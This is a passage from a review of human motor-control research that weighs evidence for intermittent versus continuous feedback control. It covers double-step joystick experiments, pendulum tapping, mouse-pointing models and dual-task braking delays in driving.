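With a single channel and a constant wait, the slope would be −1. The same reconstruction gives slopes of about −0.5 to −0.6 for the zero-order object, −0.4 for the first-order one and −0.2 to −0.3 for the second-order ones.

The second-order slopes are shallow mainly because RT2 was shorter when the jumps were 150 milliseconds apart than when they were 250 milliseconds apart. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that people sometimes took in both jumps together at the shortest interval, which would mean they wait 150 to 250 milliseconds before reading the target's position. This is plausible, but only one of the tested intervals was short enough to show the drop. Without that interval, the slope is about −0.5 for both objects.

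Van de Kamp and colleagues infer from the shallower slopes that people controlling higher-order objects start more corrections without a jump to prompt them. But frequent unprompted corrections should also have made RT1 rise with the interval. A refractory period that varies between trials explains the slopes more easily, because it flattens them without changing RT1. The slopes are therefore compatible with a single channel but do not specifically support one.

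### Jumps in the same direction

The results were different when the second jump continued in the direction of the first. With the zero-order object, the second response was late at intervals up to 300 milliseconds, but the greatest delay was 78 milliseconds, half the greatest delay for reversals. With the first- and second-order objects, RT1 and RT2 did not differ significantly, even when the researchers pooled the two second-order objects to gain statistical power.

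Van de Kamp and colleagues think people can adjust an existing plan without waiting. Suppose the stick sets the dot's velocity and the person is moving the dot 10 millimetres to the right. If the target jumps another 10 millimetres to the right, the person only has to delay bringing the stick back to the centre. If the target jumps back, they have to stop the dot and start a new movement. With the zero-order object, a further jump in the same direction requires another hand movement, which may explain why people were slightly late in that case too.

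Experiments on stopping support this explanation. Horstmann (2003), in *The psychological refractory period of stopping*, found that people were slow to stop an action when the signal to stop came soon after another signal, much as they were slow to start one. A signal to continue an action did not cause this interference. Horstmann concluded that the bottleneck lay in selecting or starting a new response, and that choosing between responses was not enough to cause it. These results closely match the joystick results if reversing an object counts as stopping and continuing to push it counts as continuing.

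The other possibility is that the analysis missed the delay. When the target jumps further in the same direction, the person may respond just by keeping the stick where it is, so there is little movement from which the model can estimate a reaction time. Reaction times also varied more with higher-order objects. The middle 90% spanned about 200 milliseconds with the zero-order object and 460 to 480 with the second-order ones. A delay of 78 milliseconds, as in the zero-order task, could easily go unnoticed amid that much variation.

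Van de Kamp and colleagues think it less likely that they missed an effect, because their method worked on simulated records with different amounts of noise. They are probably right that people do not delay their responses as long as they do with reversals, since an average delay of 200 milliseconds or more should have been visible, but their results do not rule out a shorter one.

### System order and a fixed limit

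The refractory duration was about twice as long for the second-order objects as for the zero-order one in the same people. The different sets of intervals do not explain this, because people responded on time at intervals of 300 and 500 milliseconds with the zero-order object, but late at 350, 450 and 550 with the second-order ones. The brain therefore cannot pause for the same length of time after every correction. It could still have a fixed minimum pause, with extra time for harder tasks.

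Instability made no detectable difference to the refractory period. An error in the unstable pendulum grows about 1.8-fold in 550 milliseconds but only 1.3-fold in 250, so people had a good reason to shorten the period. Van de Kamp and colleagues infer from the effect of system order that people flexibly select an interval to suit the object, but the result for instability makes a free choice less likely. It suggests that people need more time when they have to deal with velocity as well as position, and cannot shorten that time even when the task is urgent. However, because its intervals were 100 milliseconds apart, the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

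The refractory duration may also depend on how long the first movement takes. After each pair of jumps, the researchers allowed 1 to 2 seconds for recovery with the zero-order object, but 4 to 5 seconds with the second-order ones. If people used feedback continuously but were slow to reverse a movement in progress, they would respond late only to reversals, and over longer intervals with higher-order objects, because those movements last longer. This would produce much of the same pattern even if people never ignored feedback.

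Researchers could test this explanation by varying the size of the first jump while keeping the object the same. If larger jumps take longer to complete and also lengthen the refractory duration, the delay depends on the movement's progress. If the refractory duration stays the same, planning time is a better explanation.

Practice might shorten the refractory period too. People had less than ten minutes to learn to control the second-order object, whereas the students who learned to do two tasks together with almost no loss practised for five sessions. Three of the thirteen participants were especially good at the joystick task because of earlier experience or gaming, but a group average cannot show whether these three were less refractory.

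### Following a target with the whole body

A joystick task involves fine hand control, which may not be typical of movement in general. In the companion study, van de Kamp and colleagues asked eight people aged 27 to 59 to follow a jumping target by swaying. A television showed the target and the position of the person's head, and the interval between jumps ranged from 0.2 to 4 seconds.

RT1 averaged 357 milliseconds and RT2 averaged 431. About 100 milliseconds of each came from the display delay. Without it, people took about as long to respond to the first jump as they did when controlling a second-order object with the joystick. RT2 was significantly delayed at intervals up to 500 milliseconds, and the next interval tested was 800. RT2 was delayed by 200 milliseconds at the 300-millisecond interval and by less at the 200-millisecond interval. RT1 again did not depend on the interval.

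The researchers calculated the refractory duration in three ways. The longest interval with a late response gave 500 milliseconds, a line fitted freely to the late responses gave 145 milliseconds, and a line with its slope fixed at −1 gave 465 milliseconds. They point out that 465 is close to 500 and report similar agreement in the joystick study.

This agreement is weaker support for a single channel than it seems. A line fitted with a fixed slope of −1 passes through the average of the data, so its estimate is the average delay plus the average interval. The three intervals with late responses averaged 333 milliseconds, and the average delay at those intervals was about 132 milliseconds, giving an estimate of about 465 milliseconds. An average delay of 20 milliseconds would still have given an estimate of 353 milliseconds. When the slope was fitted freely, the line was almost flat, with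 a slope of about −0.04, so these data do not show the steady fall in delay as the interval grows that the fixed line assumes.

The study also combined reversals with jumps in the same direction to gain statistical power, so it cannot show whether swaying people respond late only to reversals. If they do, the delay for reversals alone must have been about twice the measured average.

A third experiment came closer to natural balancing. Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for refractoriness in a whole-body human balance task*, strapped 14 standing people to a rigid frame that pivoted at the ankles. A motor moved the frame according to the electrical activity of two lower-leg muscles, and people tried to follow a jumping target. RT1 averaged 245 milliseconds and RT2 averaged 311, and the two differed at intervals up to 500 milliseconds. But RT1 also varied with the interval,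 which is evidence against simple refractoriness by the joystick study's criteria. People may have been making corrections of their own when the first jump came, which would delay some first responses too.

An earlier pilot agrees with the zero-order result. Van de Kamp, Gawthrop and Loram (2011), in *Measuring the Refractory Period in a visual-manual pursuit task*, found an average refractory period of 284 milliseconds in ten people. Like the later studies, the pilot used an ARMA model to find the reaction times, and the four experiments share several researchers, so an error in the method could affect them all. Gollee and colleagues later built on the figures of 350 and 550 milliseconds, but their participants responded to a continuous disturbance, so that experiment did not measure RT2 again.

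### Fast corrections during a reach

Experiments on reaching show that people can sometimes reverse a correction almost without delay. In *Fast and fine-tuned corrections*, Oostwoud Wijdenes, Brenner and Smeets (2011) asked people to move a finger 62 centimetres across a screen to a dot, which took about 0.36 seconds. In some trials the dot jumped 2 centimetres up or down. In others it jumped and then returned, after 200 milliseconds for one group and 60 milliseconds for another.

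People began most corrections about 100 milliseconds after a jump. When the return came 200 milliseconds after the jump, they responded to it 4 milliseconds later than to a single jump at the same moment. When it came after 60 milliseconds, the delay was 10 milliseconds. Neither delay was significant. With a refractory period of 250 milliseconds, as in the zero-order joystick task, the simple rule predicts delays of 50 and 190 milliseconds. The 60 millisecond result comes from only six people, but the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 22 milliseconds, far below the predicted 190.

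The researchers measured these times from averages of 15 repetitions, which could hide a mixture of prompt and late responses. Such a mixture should also weaken the average correction, but they found no significant difference in strength between corrections to the return and corrections to a single late jump.

These corrections may be too fast for the voluntary loop, which takes more than 120 milliseconds. Some researchers attribute them to an "automatic pilot" that works only during an ongoing movement. *Are online corrections to visual targets really a distinct class of movement?* tests this idea by measuring muscle activity and force when a target jumps and people follow it, stop, or ignore the jump.

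If the corrections are automatic, people could still have a refractory voluntary process that works above faster ones. The corrections would still limit how far the joystick results apply to everyday movement, because people could adjust a reach without waiting hundreds of milliseconds.

The correction changed direction here, as it did in the joystick task. One could argue that the return jump only required people to amend their plan, because the finger was still travelling towards the same dot. But explaining one result as an amendment and the other as a new plan is convincing only if researchers can say beforehand which changes need a new plan. Otherwise, they could use the distinction to explain any result.

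### Continuous models that remain possible

The joystick results show that a controller with a fixed delay and fixed gains cannot fully explain how people respond to reversals, even if it has an observer and a predictor. Such a controller could still explain how people respond to jumps in the same direction during sustained control, where they showed no detectable delay.

The results do not rule out a continuous controller that briefly becomes less responsive after each jump, or one that is slow to reverse a movement in progress. Neither would have to ignore feedback for a fixed period.

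A person could also choose goals intermittently while using feedback continuously to reach them. In these experiments, each target jump changed where people were supposed to move the object or their head. A planner that can only change the goal every few hundred milliseconds would respond late to the second jump, while a continuous feedback loop below it could still be steadying the pendulum around the old goal.

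Researchers could separate this account from the event-driven model by making the target jump and then, 200 milliseconds later, pushing the controlled object in the direction that requires a reversal. The response to the push should be late if all voluntary feedback waits for the minimum interval to end, but as quick as it would be without the jump if only the choice of goal has to wait. Reflexes could confound the result if the push moved the person's body, so pushing only the dot would give a clearer answer.

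## Whether intermittent control explains human bandwidth and variability

Late second responses show that people sometimes have to wait before they can correct a movement. Supporters of intermittent control also argue that separate corrections are enough to control a difficult object well, and that the time between corrections explains why human control is slow and irregular.

### Balancing a pendulum by tapping

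In *Human control of an inverted pendulum*, Loram, Lakie and colleagues (2010) tested whether people could manage with only separate corrections. Eleven adults used a sensitive joystick to balance a virtual pendulum that fell about as fast as a standing person would. An unpredictable disturbance kept pushing the pendulum, and a dot on an oscilloscope showed its position. In some trials the participants held the stick throughout. In others they could only tap it gently, so nothing they saw between taps could affect the pendulum until the next tap.

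Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The researchers asked participants to keep the dot in the centre, to keep it still anywhere on the screen, or to keep it on the screen while waiting as long as possible before intervening.

Everyone found tapping easy, and it gave better control than holding the stick. When people tried to keep the dot centred, it deviated by 2.4 millimetres with tapping and 3.3 with continuous contact (*p* = 0.03). Across those trials and the ones where people tried to keep the dot still, its speed was 4.4 millimetres a second with tapping and 5.5 with continuous contact (*p* = 0.01).

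The most common rate was two taps a second, which fell to 0.6 when people tried to intervene as little as possible. If the pendulum's time constant is about 0.9 seconds, an error grows about 1.7-fold between taps at the faster rate and about sixfold at the slower one. People can therefore keep the pendulum up with few corrections if they accept larger swings. *Do physiological time delays provide the reason for intermittent, visual-manual control?* (van de Kamp and Loram, 2011) reports a median interval of 0.45 seconds between taps when people tried to control position, and treats its physiological cause as an open question.

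In a fuller paper in 2011, Loram, Gollee and colleagues also changed how strongly the pendulum responded to the joystick. People coped better with this change, and responded to the pendulum with a shorter delay, when they tapped the joystick than when they kept continuous contact with it. The researchers concluded that people control such an object through a series of ballistic actions, at an optimum rate of two a second.

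### Whether holding the stick works the same way

The experiment shows that people can balance this kind of object without continuous control, but not that they also make separate corrections when they hold the stick. If they made the same corrections either way, the results should have been similar, but tapping was better. One possible reason is that a hand resting on a sensitive stick keeps adding small unintended movements, while a tap adds them only for a moment. Tapping could then outperform continuous contact even if people who hold the stick use feedback continuously.

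The result for joystick strength also has more than one possible explanation. After each tap, a person can see its effect before choosing the next. Suppose each tap is meant to remove all the remaining error, which starts at 10 millimetres, and the stick suddenly becomes 50% stronger. The first tap overshoots by 5 millimetres, the next by 2.5, and the error soon disappears.

Suppose a continuous controller moves the dot at 5 millimetres a second for every millimetre of error measured 250 milliseconds earlier. After the same change, the dot would swing more and more widely. If the controller had started at 4 millimetres a second instead, the swings would still die away. The experiment therefore shows that tapping was more robust than the way these people used continuous contact, but not that it is more robust than every form of continuous control.

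Tapping also makes only the action intermittent, because people can watch the dot all the time and use the latest information to decide when and how hard to tap. In their 2014 review, Loram and colleagues argue that people who want the best control tap as fast as their refractory period allows. Two taps a second fits a refractory duration of about half a second. However, in four trials people mostly tapped four or five times a second, which would be impossible with that refractory duration if every tap were a new decision. They may have planned several taps as one action, but then the number of taps does not always equal the number of corrections.

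### The sampling limit

If a controller reads the dot's position every half second, a dot that moves back and forth twice a second will appear not to move at all. With readings *T* seconds apart, the controller can represent only changes slower than

1/(2*T*) cycles per second,

which engineers call the Nyquist limit. If *T* equals the longest interval at which van de Kamp and colleagues found a late response to a reversal, the limits are:

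| Controlled object | *T* (s) | Sampling limit (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero order | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| First order | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Second order | 0.55 | 0.9 |

These limits are close to the 1 to 2 Hz at which people typically stop following unpredicted signals. In the tapping experiment, the researchers measured coherence, which shows how consistently the stick's movement follows the disturbance at each frequency, from 0 (no consistent relationship) to 1 (perfectly consistent). Both tapping and continuous contact lost significant coherence beyond 1 to 2 Hz.

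Loram and colleagues attribute this limit to a sampling rate of two to four times a second. But the most common tapping rate was two a second, which gives a limit of 1 Hz, at the bottom of the measured range. A limit of 2 Hz needs four samples a second, or one every 0.25 seconds, which is less than half the refractory duration for a second-order object. The sampling argument therefore predicts the limit only approximately.

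The calculation also assumes that readings are evenly spaced and contain only position. If the spacing is irregular, some readings will be closer together than average, and the controller may respond to some faster changes. If each reading contains velocity as well as position, the theoretical limit doubles to 1/*T*, or 1.8 Hz for the second-order object. In the event-driven model, however, *T* is only the minimum interval, and longer intervals would lower the limit.

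The limit applies only to changes that people cannot predict. Someone who knows how a target will move, as Ellson and Gray's participants did, can plan several reversals as one action. Fast movement along a familiar path is therefore consistent with intermittent control.

### Sampling, delay and noise

A continuous controller can have almost the same bandwidth as an intermittent one. The quarter-cycle calculation, which uses only a person's delay, gives limits of 2 Hz for first-order objects and 1.1 Hz for second-order ones. The sampling argument also predicts a lower limit for second-order objects. The two sets of limits are too close to distinguish convincingly when the measured limit is a range of 1 to 2 Hz.

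Delay alone does not explain the loss of coherence, because a linear controller with a constant delay and no noise has a coherence of 1 at every frequency. The continuous account also needs noise, which can hide people's weak responses to fast disturbances. Irregular sampling can reduce coherence without noise, because the response to the same disturbance depends on when the last correction happened.

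Loram and colleagues also cite their earlier studies of balancing, in which people made adjustments at about the same rate when the pendulum fell faster and needed quicker corrections, and when they used different combinations of senses. Loram and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the person rather than in the interaction between the person and the pendulum, though they accept that this older evidence is circumstantial. A delay in the person that stayed the same when the pendulum changed could also produce a constant rhythm. Susilaradeya and colleagues found that the rhythm of tracking slowed when they added delay to the screen, which a fixed limit on the rate of corrections does not predict.

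Loram and colleagues apply the bandwidth argument to standing too. When ten people stood quietly, only 0.36% of the power in the forward and backward movement of the force under their feet lay above 2 Hz. They therefore predict that people regulate balance mainly through the slow, intermittent loop. But the intermittent and continuous models behave almost alike at such low frequencies, so the measurement does not favour either.

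### Producing the remnant without noise

Supporters of intermittent control also have to explain the remnant, which defenders of continuous control attribute to noise in the senses and muscles. In 2017, Gollee and colleagues asked whether irregular sampling could produce it instead.

Twelve adults kept hold of a joystick while they controlled a first-order object and an unstable second-order one. They tried to keep the dot in the centre with the first-order object, and pursued each of the three goals from the tapping experiment in separate trials with the second-order object.

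The disturbance contained 100 frequencies, from 0.1 to 10 Hz in steps of 0.1 Hz. A linear controller without noise responds only at those frequencies, so any power halfway between them, for example at 0.15 Hz, has to come from the remnant.

The researchers compared three models. The first was a continuous controller with an observer and a predictor but no noise. The second added noise to what this controller observed, with a separate strength at each of 100 frequencies. The third was the event-driven intermittent controller, which had no noise. Its sampling depended on a position threshold, a velocity threshold and a sampling delay. The table gives the total power of the stick's movement in each simulation as a percentage of the power in people's movements:

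| Task | Continuous, no noise | Continuous, with noise | Intermittent, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, keep the dot centred | 48% | 97% | 77% |
| Second order, keep the dot centred | 36% | 99% | 85% |
| Second order, keep the dot still | 35% | 98% | 88% |
| Second order, wait as long as possible | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The intermittent controller produced most of the missing power without any random input. It also reproduced how the coherence limit changed between tasks, but so did the continuous controller with noise. Irregular sampling is therefore a possible source of the remnant, as is noise.

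These percentages do not measure how accurately a model predicts the stick's movement, because a simulation can have the right power at a given frequency and still move left when the person moves right. The intermittent controller is deterministic, so if it is correct, it should also predict the irregular movements from moment to moment. That would be a much stricter test, although a small error in the timing of one correction could throw off all the later ones.

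Gollee and colleagues stress that their intermittent controller needed far fewer settings than the noise model, but this comparison makes the noise model look more complicated than it has to be. The noise it needed on velocity was close to white noise, which has the same strength at every frequency, so a model with only one or two noise settings might have fitted nearly as well. The researchers also readjusted the intermittent controller's other settings to fit the total power, but not the continuous controller's. The intermittent controller still fitted the power spectra less closely, with about twice the noise model's error in three tasks and 1.5 times its error in the fourth.

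### How the remnant changed with the instructions

The noise model was bound to fit well because the researchers calculated its noise from the remnant itself. A better test is whether that noise behaved like noise in the body. Levison and colleagues found in 1969 that the noise stayed in proportion to the dot's movement when they changed the object or the disturbance. Noise in the muscles or senses should also affect a broad range of frequencies.

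Gollee and colleagues found a different pattern when they changed the instructions. When participants switched from keeping the dot centred to keeping it still, the model needed about four times as much noise below 0.1 Hz, but little more above 0.3 Hz. When they switched from keeping it still to waiting as long as possible, the model needed about ten times as much noise above 0.15 Hz, but no significant increase below that. Noise that simply grows with the signal does not explain these changes.

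This is the study's best evidence against a purely noise-based account. But the researchers told people to wait so that they would ignore errors until the dot came near the edge of the screen, and a model with thresholds should do well in that condition. The change from keeping the dot centred to keeping it still is more informative, since neither instruction told people to wait. But people who don't care where the dot is may also change their aim slowly during a trial. Levison and colleagues had already listed changes in the controller over time as a possible source of the remnant.

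### The fitted intervals

When people kept the dot centred, the intermittent controller's open-loop intervals clustered around 300–350 milliseconds for the first-order object and 550–600 for the second-order object. Gollee and colleagues point out that these values match the refractory durations of 350 and 550 milliseconds from the double-step experiments. The intervals also changed sensibly with the instructions, rising to around 800–1,000 milliseconds when people were told to keep the dot still and 1,800–2,200 when they were told to wait as long as possible.

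However, the match is between two different quantities. The refractory duration corresponds to the model's minimum open-loop interval, which Gollee and colleagues set to the sampling delay plus 50 milliseconds. When people kept the dot centred, this minimum averaged about 145 milliseconds for the first-order object and 185 for the second-order object. Intervals longer than this minimum occurred because the error took time to reach the threshold. If the target made two large jumps 400 milliseconds apart, the fitted controller could respond to the second without a refractory delay, but people responded late at that interval with second-order objects. The settings that let the model explain the remnant therefore would not reproduce the PRP.

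Another test is to change the size of the disturbance. Gollee and colleagues expect a large enough disturbance to trigger corrections at the maximum rate. If thresholds are fixed, the corrections would then become more regular, and the remnant would no longer grow in proportion to the disturbance. Levison and colleagues found that it did. Intermittent control could still explain their result if people raise their thresholds when disturbances are larger, but researchers would need evidence of this other than a fit to the remnant.

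Gollee and colleagues suggest that the noise in the continuous model may represent irregular sampling, so they do not treat noise and sampling as strict rivals. They also accept that their results do not show whether decisions take place within the feedback loop or occasionally adjust a fast loop that runs continuously. They think that distinguishing these possibilities requires recordings from inside the brain.

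### Intermittent models of mouse pointing

Mouse pointing is a different kind of test, because the target stays still and people choose how to approach it. *Control Theoretic Models of Pointing* (Müller, Oulasvirta and Murray-Smith, 2017) compared four control models of how people move a mouse to a target. One, the second-order lag, moves the pointer as if a spring pulled it towards the target against friction.

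Álvarez Martín, Gollee and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent Control as a Model of Mouse Movements*, used the same recordings to compare that model with event-driven intermittent control. Twelve people had clicked back and forth between two targets as quickly as they could while keeping errors below 5%. The researchers described each task by its index of difficulty,

log₂(*D*/*W* + 1),

where *D* is the distance between the targets and *W* is their width. With targets 212 millimetres apart, the index was 2 when they were 70.6 millimetres wide and 8 when they were only 0.83 millimetres wide. People moved almost continuously between the wide targets. With the narrow ones, they made a fast initial movement and then several small corrections.

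To compare the models, Álvarez Martín and colleagues calculated how much the positions and velocities in each simulation differed from those in the recordings. At the 212 millimetre distance, the intermittent model was closer on average in 46 of 48 comparisons, covering twelve people at four levels of difficulty. Both exceptions were at the easiest level, where the model had no clear advantage for three other people either.

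This result is weak evidence about whether people use feedback intermittently, because the models also differed in how they produced variation. The intermittent simulation used 20 controllers for each person and task, each fitted to a different pair of movements, and switched between them at random. The continuous simulation used one controller for all of a person's movements in a task. Switching between 20 continuous controllers would also have produced more varied movements. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of controllers.

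The fitted intervals also provide little support for a long refractory period. Most of the minimum open-loop intervals were 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, and 0.03 was the shortest the researchers allowed. The controller could therefore use feedback 20 to 33 times a second, which is close to continuous control. Its actual intervals were sometimes longer than 0.25 seconds, particularly for harder targets, because it also waited for the error to pass a threshold.

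Álvarez Martín and colleagues then fixed the minimum interval at 0.3 seconds and fitted only four settings. The new models were almost as accurate, although slightly worse at the easiest level. So the mouse-pointing recordings are compatible with both a long refractory period and one a tenth as long, probably because the targets never moved unexpectedly and people could plan most of each movement in advance.

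### Recent pointing models

Newer models often combine intermittent planning with noise. Do, Chang and Lee (2021), in *A Simulation Model of Intermittently Controlled*, simulated a computer user who sees the target and pointer imperfectly and replans the pointer's movement at intervals. In such a model, intermittent planning and noise can both cause variation, so a good fit does not show how much comes from each. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) instead models a person who uses feedback throughout the movement.

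*Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reviews both approaches and describes intermittent control as a closer match to the separate submovements in people's pointing. *Short-time, Wavelet-inspired Mouse Submovement Detection* (2026) starts from the same view and presents a method for detecting submovements in mouse recordings. It cites evidence that submovements become larger and fewer as people recover from a stroke, and slower and more separate in Parkinson's disease. Submovements may therefore help measure a person's motor control, whether or not they come from intermittent feedback.

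The 2026 review also notes that many control models need new settings for each target or user. It contrasts them with models based on active inference, a theory in which people act to bring what they sense into line with what they expect. The active inference models reproduced different styles of pointing at easy and hard targets with one set of settings. Álvarez Martín and colleagues fitted their controllers separately to each person and task, so their results do not show whether the intermittent model could do the same.

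A model with many adjustable settings may fit the data well for reasons that have little to do with the timing of feedback. Lee and colleagues observe that intermittent control theory specifies when a person updates a command but not which variable the command should control. Two intermittent models can therefore behave very differently, and their behavior may depend more on the choice of variable or the strength of the corrections than on the interval between corrections.

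A better test would make the target jump twice while the pointer is moving. A controller with a minimum interval of 0.3 seconds should respond late to a second jump that comes 0.1 seconds after the first, while one with a minimum of 0.03 seconds should respond on time.

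## How often people can correct a changing process

### Movement rate and correction rate

Measured refractory durations seem to allow two to four corrections per second. A pianist can play far more notes than that in a second because someone who knows a run of notes can choose it as a whole, without choosing each note in response to new information. If the conductor slows down halfway through the run, the pianist still takes time to respond, however fast the fingers are moving.

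In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second. The 100 milliseconds between keystrokes is shorter than most reaction times, so the typist must prepare later letters while still typing earlier ones. Seeing the text in advance makes this possible, but expert typists still slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, even though they could read those ahead too. They evidently also depend on familiar sequences that they can choose as a unit.

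Zheng and Meister measure the typist's output in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Ten keystrokes a second therefore convey about 10 bits a second. Only differences that affect the outcome count; *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Zheng and Meister find rates of roughly 10 bits a second in many activities, although their figures range from about 5 for choosing between responses in the laboratory to 30–50 for recognizing objects.

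A rate in bits per second does not determine how many corrections a person makes. Ten bits could come from ten choices between two options or from two choices among 32. If a target can only jump left or right by a fixed distance, each response conveys one bit, so a person who makes two corrections a second conveys only two bits a second. Noise also limits how much information a continuous controller can use, so a low information rate is not evidence of intermittent control.

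Planning ahead does not help with unexpected changes. The refractory durations of 250, 350 and 550 milliseconds for zero-, first- and second-order objects imply that people can correct such changes at most 4, 2.9 and 1.8 times a second. These limits assume that each correction reverses the one before. With first- and second-order objects, van de Kamp and colleagues found no detectable delay when the second jump continued in the same direction as the first, so people may be able to extend a correction sooner than they can reverse it.

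### How far an error grows before a correction begins

The cost of a late correction depends on how quickly the process changes. In an unstable process with time constant *τ*, an error that nobody corrects grows in *t* seconds by a factor of

e^(*t*/*τ*).

For the simulated pendulum that van de Kamp and colleagues used, *τ* is 0.92 seconds. A person who was ready took an average of 272 milliseconds to respond to a jump of the target, and an error grows 1.34-fold in that time. The line that the researchers fitted to the late second responses reaches 535 milliseconds when the interval between the jumps is zero, and an error would grow 1.79-fold in that time. If the person had to wait out a full refractory duration of 550 milliseconds and then took another 272 to respond, the error would grow 2.44-fold over the total of 822 milliseconds.

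The table adds a faster and a slower process, on the assumption that the person's delays stay the same:

| Time constant of the process (s) | Growth in 272 ms | Growth in 535 ms | Growth in 822 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.48 | 5.95 | 15.5 |
| 0.92 | 1.34 | 1.79 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Suppose the controlled dot must stay within 10 millimetres of the target. With the 0.92-second pendulum, a person who is ready can begin to correct an error of up to 7.4 millimetres before it passes the limit. That maximum falls to 5.6 millimetres after the longest fitted delay and to 4.1 millimetres after a full refractory wait.

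The 822 millisecond case is the least certain, because it applies the simple refractory rule with the longest interval at which a second response was still late. Measured second responses at short intervals were much quicker than 822 milliseconds. The case also requires the new error to arise immediately after the event that started the refractory period. If errors arise at random moments during the 550 millisecond refractory period, the average wait is 275 milliseconds and the average growth is about 1.84-fold, close to the figure for the longest fitted delay.

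How much the error grows also depends on its starting speed. The formula assumes the error is already growing at its natural rate, as when a pendulum has been falling for a while. A pendulum that is tilted but momentarily still falls slowly at first, so after the three delays its tilt would be only 1.04, 1.17 and 1.43 times its starting value. If a push left the pendulum moving outwards faster than the natural rate, the error would grow by more than the table shows.

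These figures are illustrative rather than measured, because they assume that people respond to disturbances as they respond to jumps of a target. A jump is visible at once, while a push on the pendulum causes an error that builds up gradually, so people may notice it later. But if the push only requires more of the correction already under way, they may not have to wait at all. The error also keeps growing for a while after the correction begins, because the stick sets the pendulum's acceleration and the person has to slow the fall before reversing it.

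The calculation shows that a refractory period would matter most in processes that change quickly. In a process with a time constant of 5 seconds, going from the shortest delay to the longest adds about 12 percentage points to the error. With a time constant of 0.3 seconds, the same change makes the error about six times as large.

### Hesitations when the other hand has to respond

Outside the laboratory, people often have to respond to something else while they steer. In *Hesitations in Continuous Tracking Induced by a Concurrent Discrete Task*, published by NASA, Klapp, Kelly and Netick studied how this affects tracking. People used a joystick in the right hand to keep a cross inside a square that moved up and down unpredictably. About every 30 seconds they heard a tone and moved a switch with the left hand. The researchers compared the right hand's tracking after a tone with its tracking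 of the same target movement when there was no tone.

A hesitation meant that the cross was off target and stayed still for at least a third of a second, starting within a second of the tone. In the first experiment, with 12 people, hesitations followed 48% of tones but occurred in only 6.5% of the comparison stretches. Of the 88 hesitations after tones, 61 lasted less than about two thirds of a second and ten lasted more than 0.83 seconds. The average error grew from 1.6 to 3.5 degrees of visual angle while the hand was still.

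The researchers used a third of a second as their cut-off for counting a pause, so it is not an estimate of the shortest pause or of a refractory period. The experiment shows that a second task can stop a person's hand during tracking for longer than a normal reaction time, but it does not show how long people have to wait between ordinary corrections.

If the bottleneck is in response selection, hesitations should be more common when the left-hand task involves a choice. Half the participants had to choose a direction from the tone's pitch, while the others knew in advance which tone would come. Hesitations followed 42% of tones with the choice and 53% without it. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the right hand clearly stopped even when the left-hand task required no choice. Bock, Wechsler and colleagues (2019), in *Dual-task interference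 and response strategies in simulated car driving*, also note that a first task can delay a second response even when the first involves no choice. If a bottleneck causes these delays, it must cover more than choosing between alternatives, and may include starting a response.

Klapp and colleagues concluded that people actively freeze the right hand during the pauses. The left hand's movement did not cause the pauses by disturbing the right hand, because 74% of them began before the left hand moved. People also weren't trading one task against the other, since their left-hand responses were no faster when the right hand paused. They didn't simply relax their grip, because pauses were about as common in another experiment where letting go would have moved the cross. In that experiment, eight people used a stick that a spring pulled to one side, and pauses followed 28% of tones, compared with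 29% in the most similar condition of the first experiment.

Instructions and practice greatly affected how often people hesitated. In the first experiment, hesitations followed 29% of tones when the researchers stressed the tracking task and 76% when they stressed the left-hand task. Eight other people practised for six days, and their hesitation rate fell from 27% on the first day to 5% on the last, while their left-hand responses also became faster. If a fixed limit on how often the hand can make corrections caused the hesitations, their rate would not have fallen like this.

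On trials without hesitations, the average tracking error in the first second after the tone was 2.1 degrees, compared with 1.9 when there was no tone, and the difference was not significant. The target could change speed every 167 milliseconds, so someone following an old plan for the whole second should have fallen noticeably behind. People therefore seem to have kept using feedback for at least part of that time, though an average over a second could miss a wait of 200 or 300 milliseconds.

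Klapp and colleagues suggest that the rare tone drew people's attention, perhaps as a mild form of startle, and that practice made it less startling. If so, the pauses were partly an effect of surprise and differed from the refractory period that follows an ordinary correction. They thought the pauses could be dangerous for helicopter pilots flying close to the ground, and recommended giving pilots fewer secondary tasks during critical parts of a flight and designing controls that tolerate brief pauses. They also worried that an emergency could disrupt a practised pilot's ability to do both tasks at once.

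### Braking soon after another task

*Central interference in driving* (2006), by Jonathan Levy, Harold Pashler and Erwin Boer, tested braking, a response that most adults have practised for years. According to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release about the study, 40 students followed another car in a simulator and braked as soon as its brake lights came on. From time to time they also saw a flash or heard a tone, once or twice, and reported how many times by pressing a key or saying "one" or "two".

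The students braked 174 milliseconds later when the signal for the other task came at the same time as the brake lights than when it came 350 milliseconds earlier. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 16 feet (5 metres) in that time. If the car in front brakes equally hard, the following car stops that much closer to it. Braking was just as slow when people heard the signal and answered aloud, so competition for the eyes or hands does not explain the delay. The interval had only a small effect on the other task, so the delay was mainly in braking.

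In a later study, *Task prioritisation in multitasking during driving*, Levy and Pashler (2008) let drivers abandon the other task, but the drivers still braked late. This weakens the idea that people delay braking only because they feel obliged to finish what they have started. It does not prove that the delay is unavoidable, because abandoning a task may take time, and people are slow to stop an action when the signal to stop comes soon after another signal.

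Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012), in *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, measured how quickly 48 drivers braked while following a car at 40 miles an hour. The drivers also responded to a colour, a tone or a vibration of the steering wheel, and the two tasks were separated by one of eight intervals, from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. Drivers took longest to press the brake, an average of 1,096 milliseconds, when the tasks came at the same time. The average fell as the interval grew to 350 milliseconds and changed little after that. The researchers had told drivers to respond to the tasks in the order they came, so caution may have caused some of the delay.

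Drivers also braked more slowly after a visual task (1,052 milliseconds on average) than after a sound (921) or a vibration (903). These differences held across the whole range of intervals, including those at which the PRP should have ended. Visual tasks therefore seem to slow braking in another way, perhaps by drawing the eyes away from the road.

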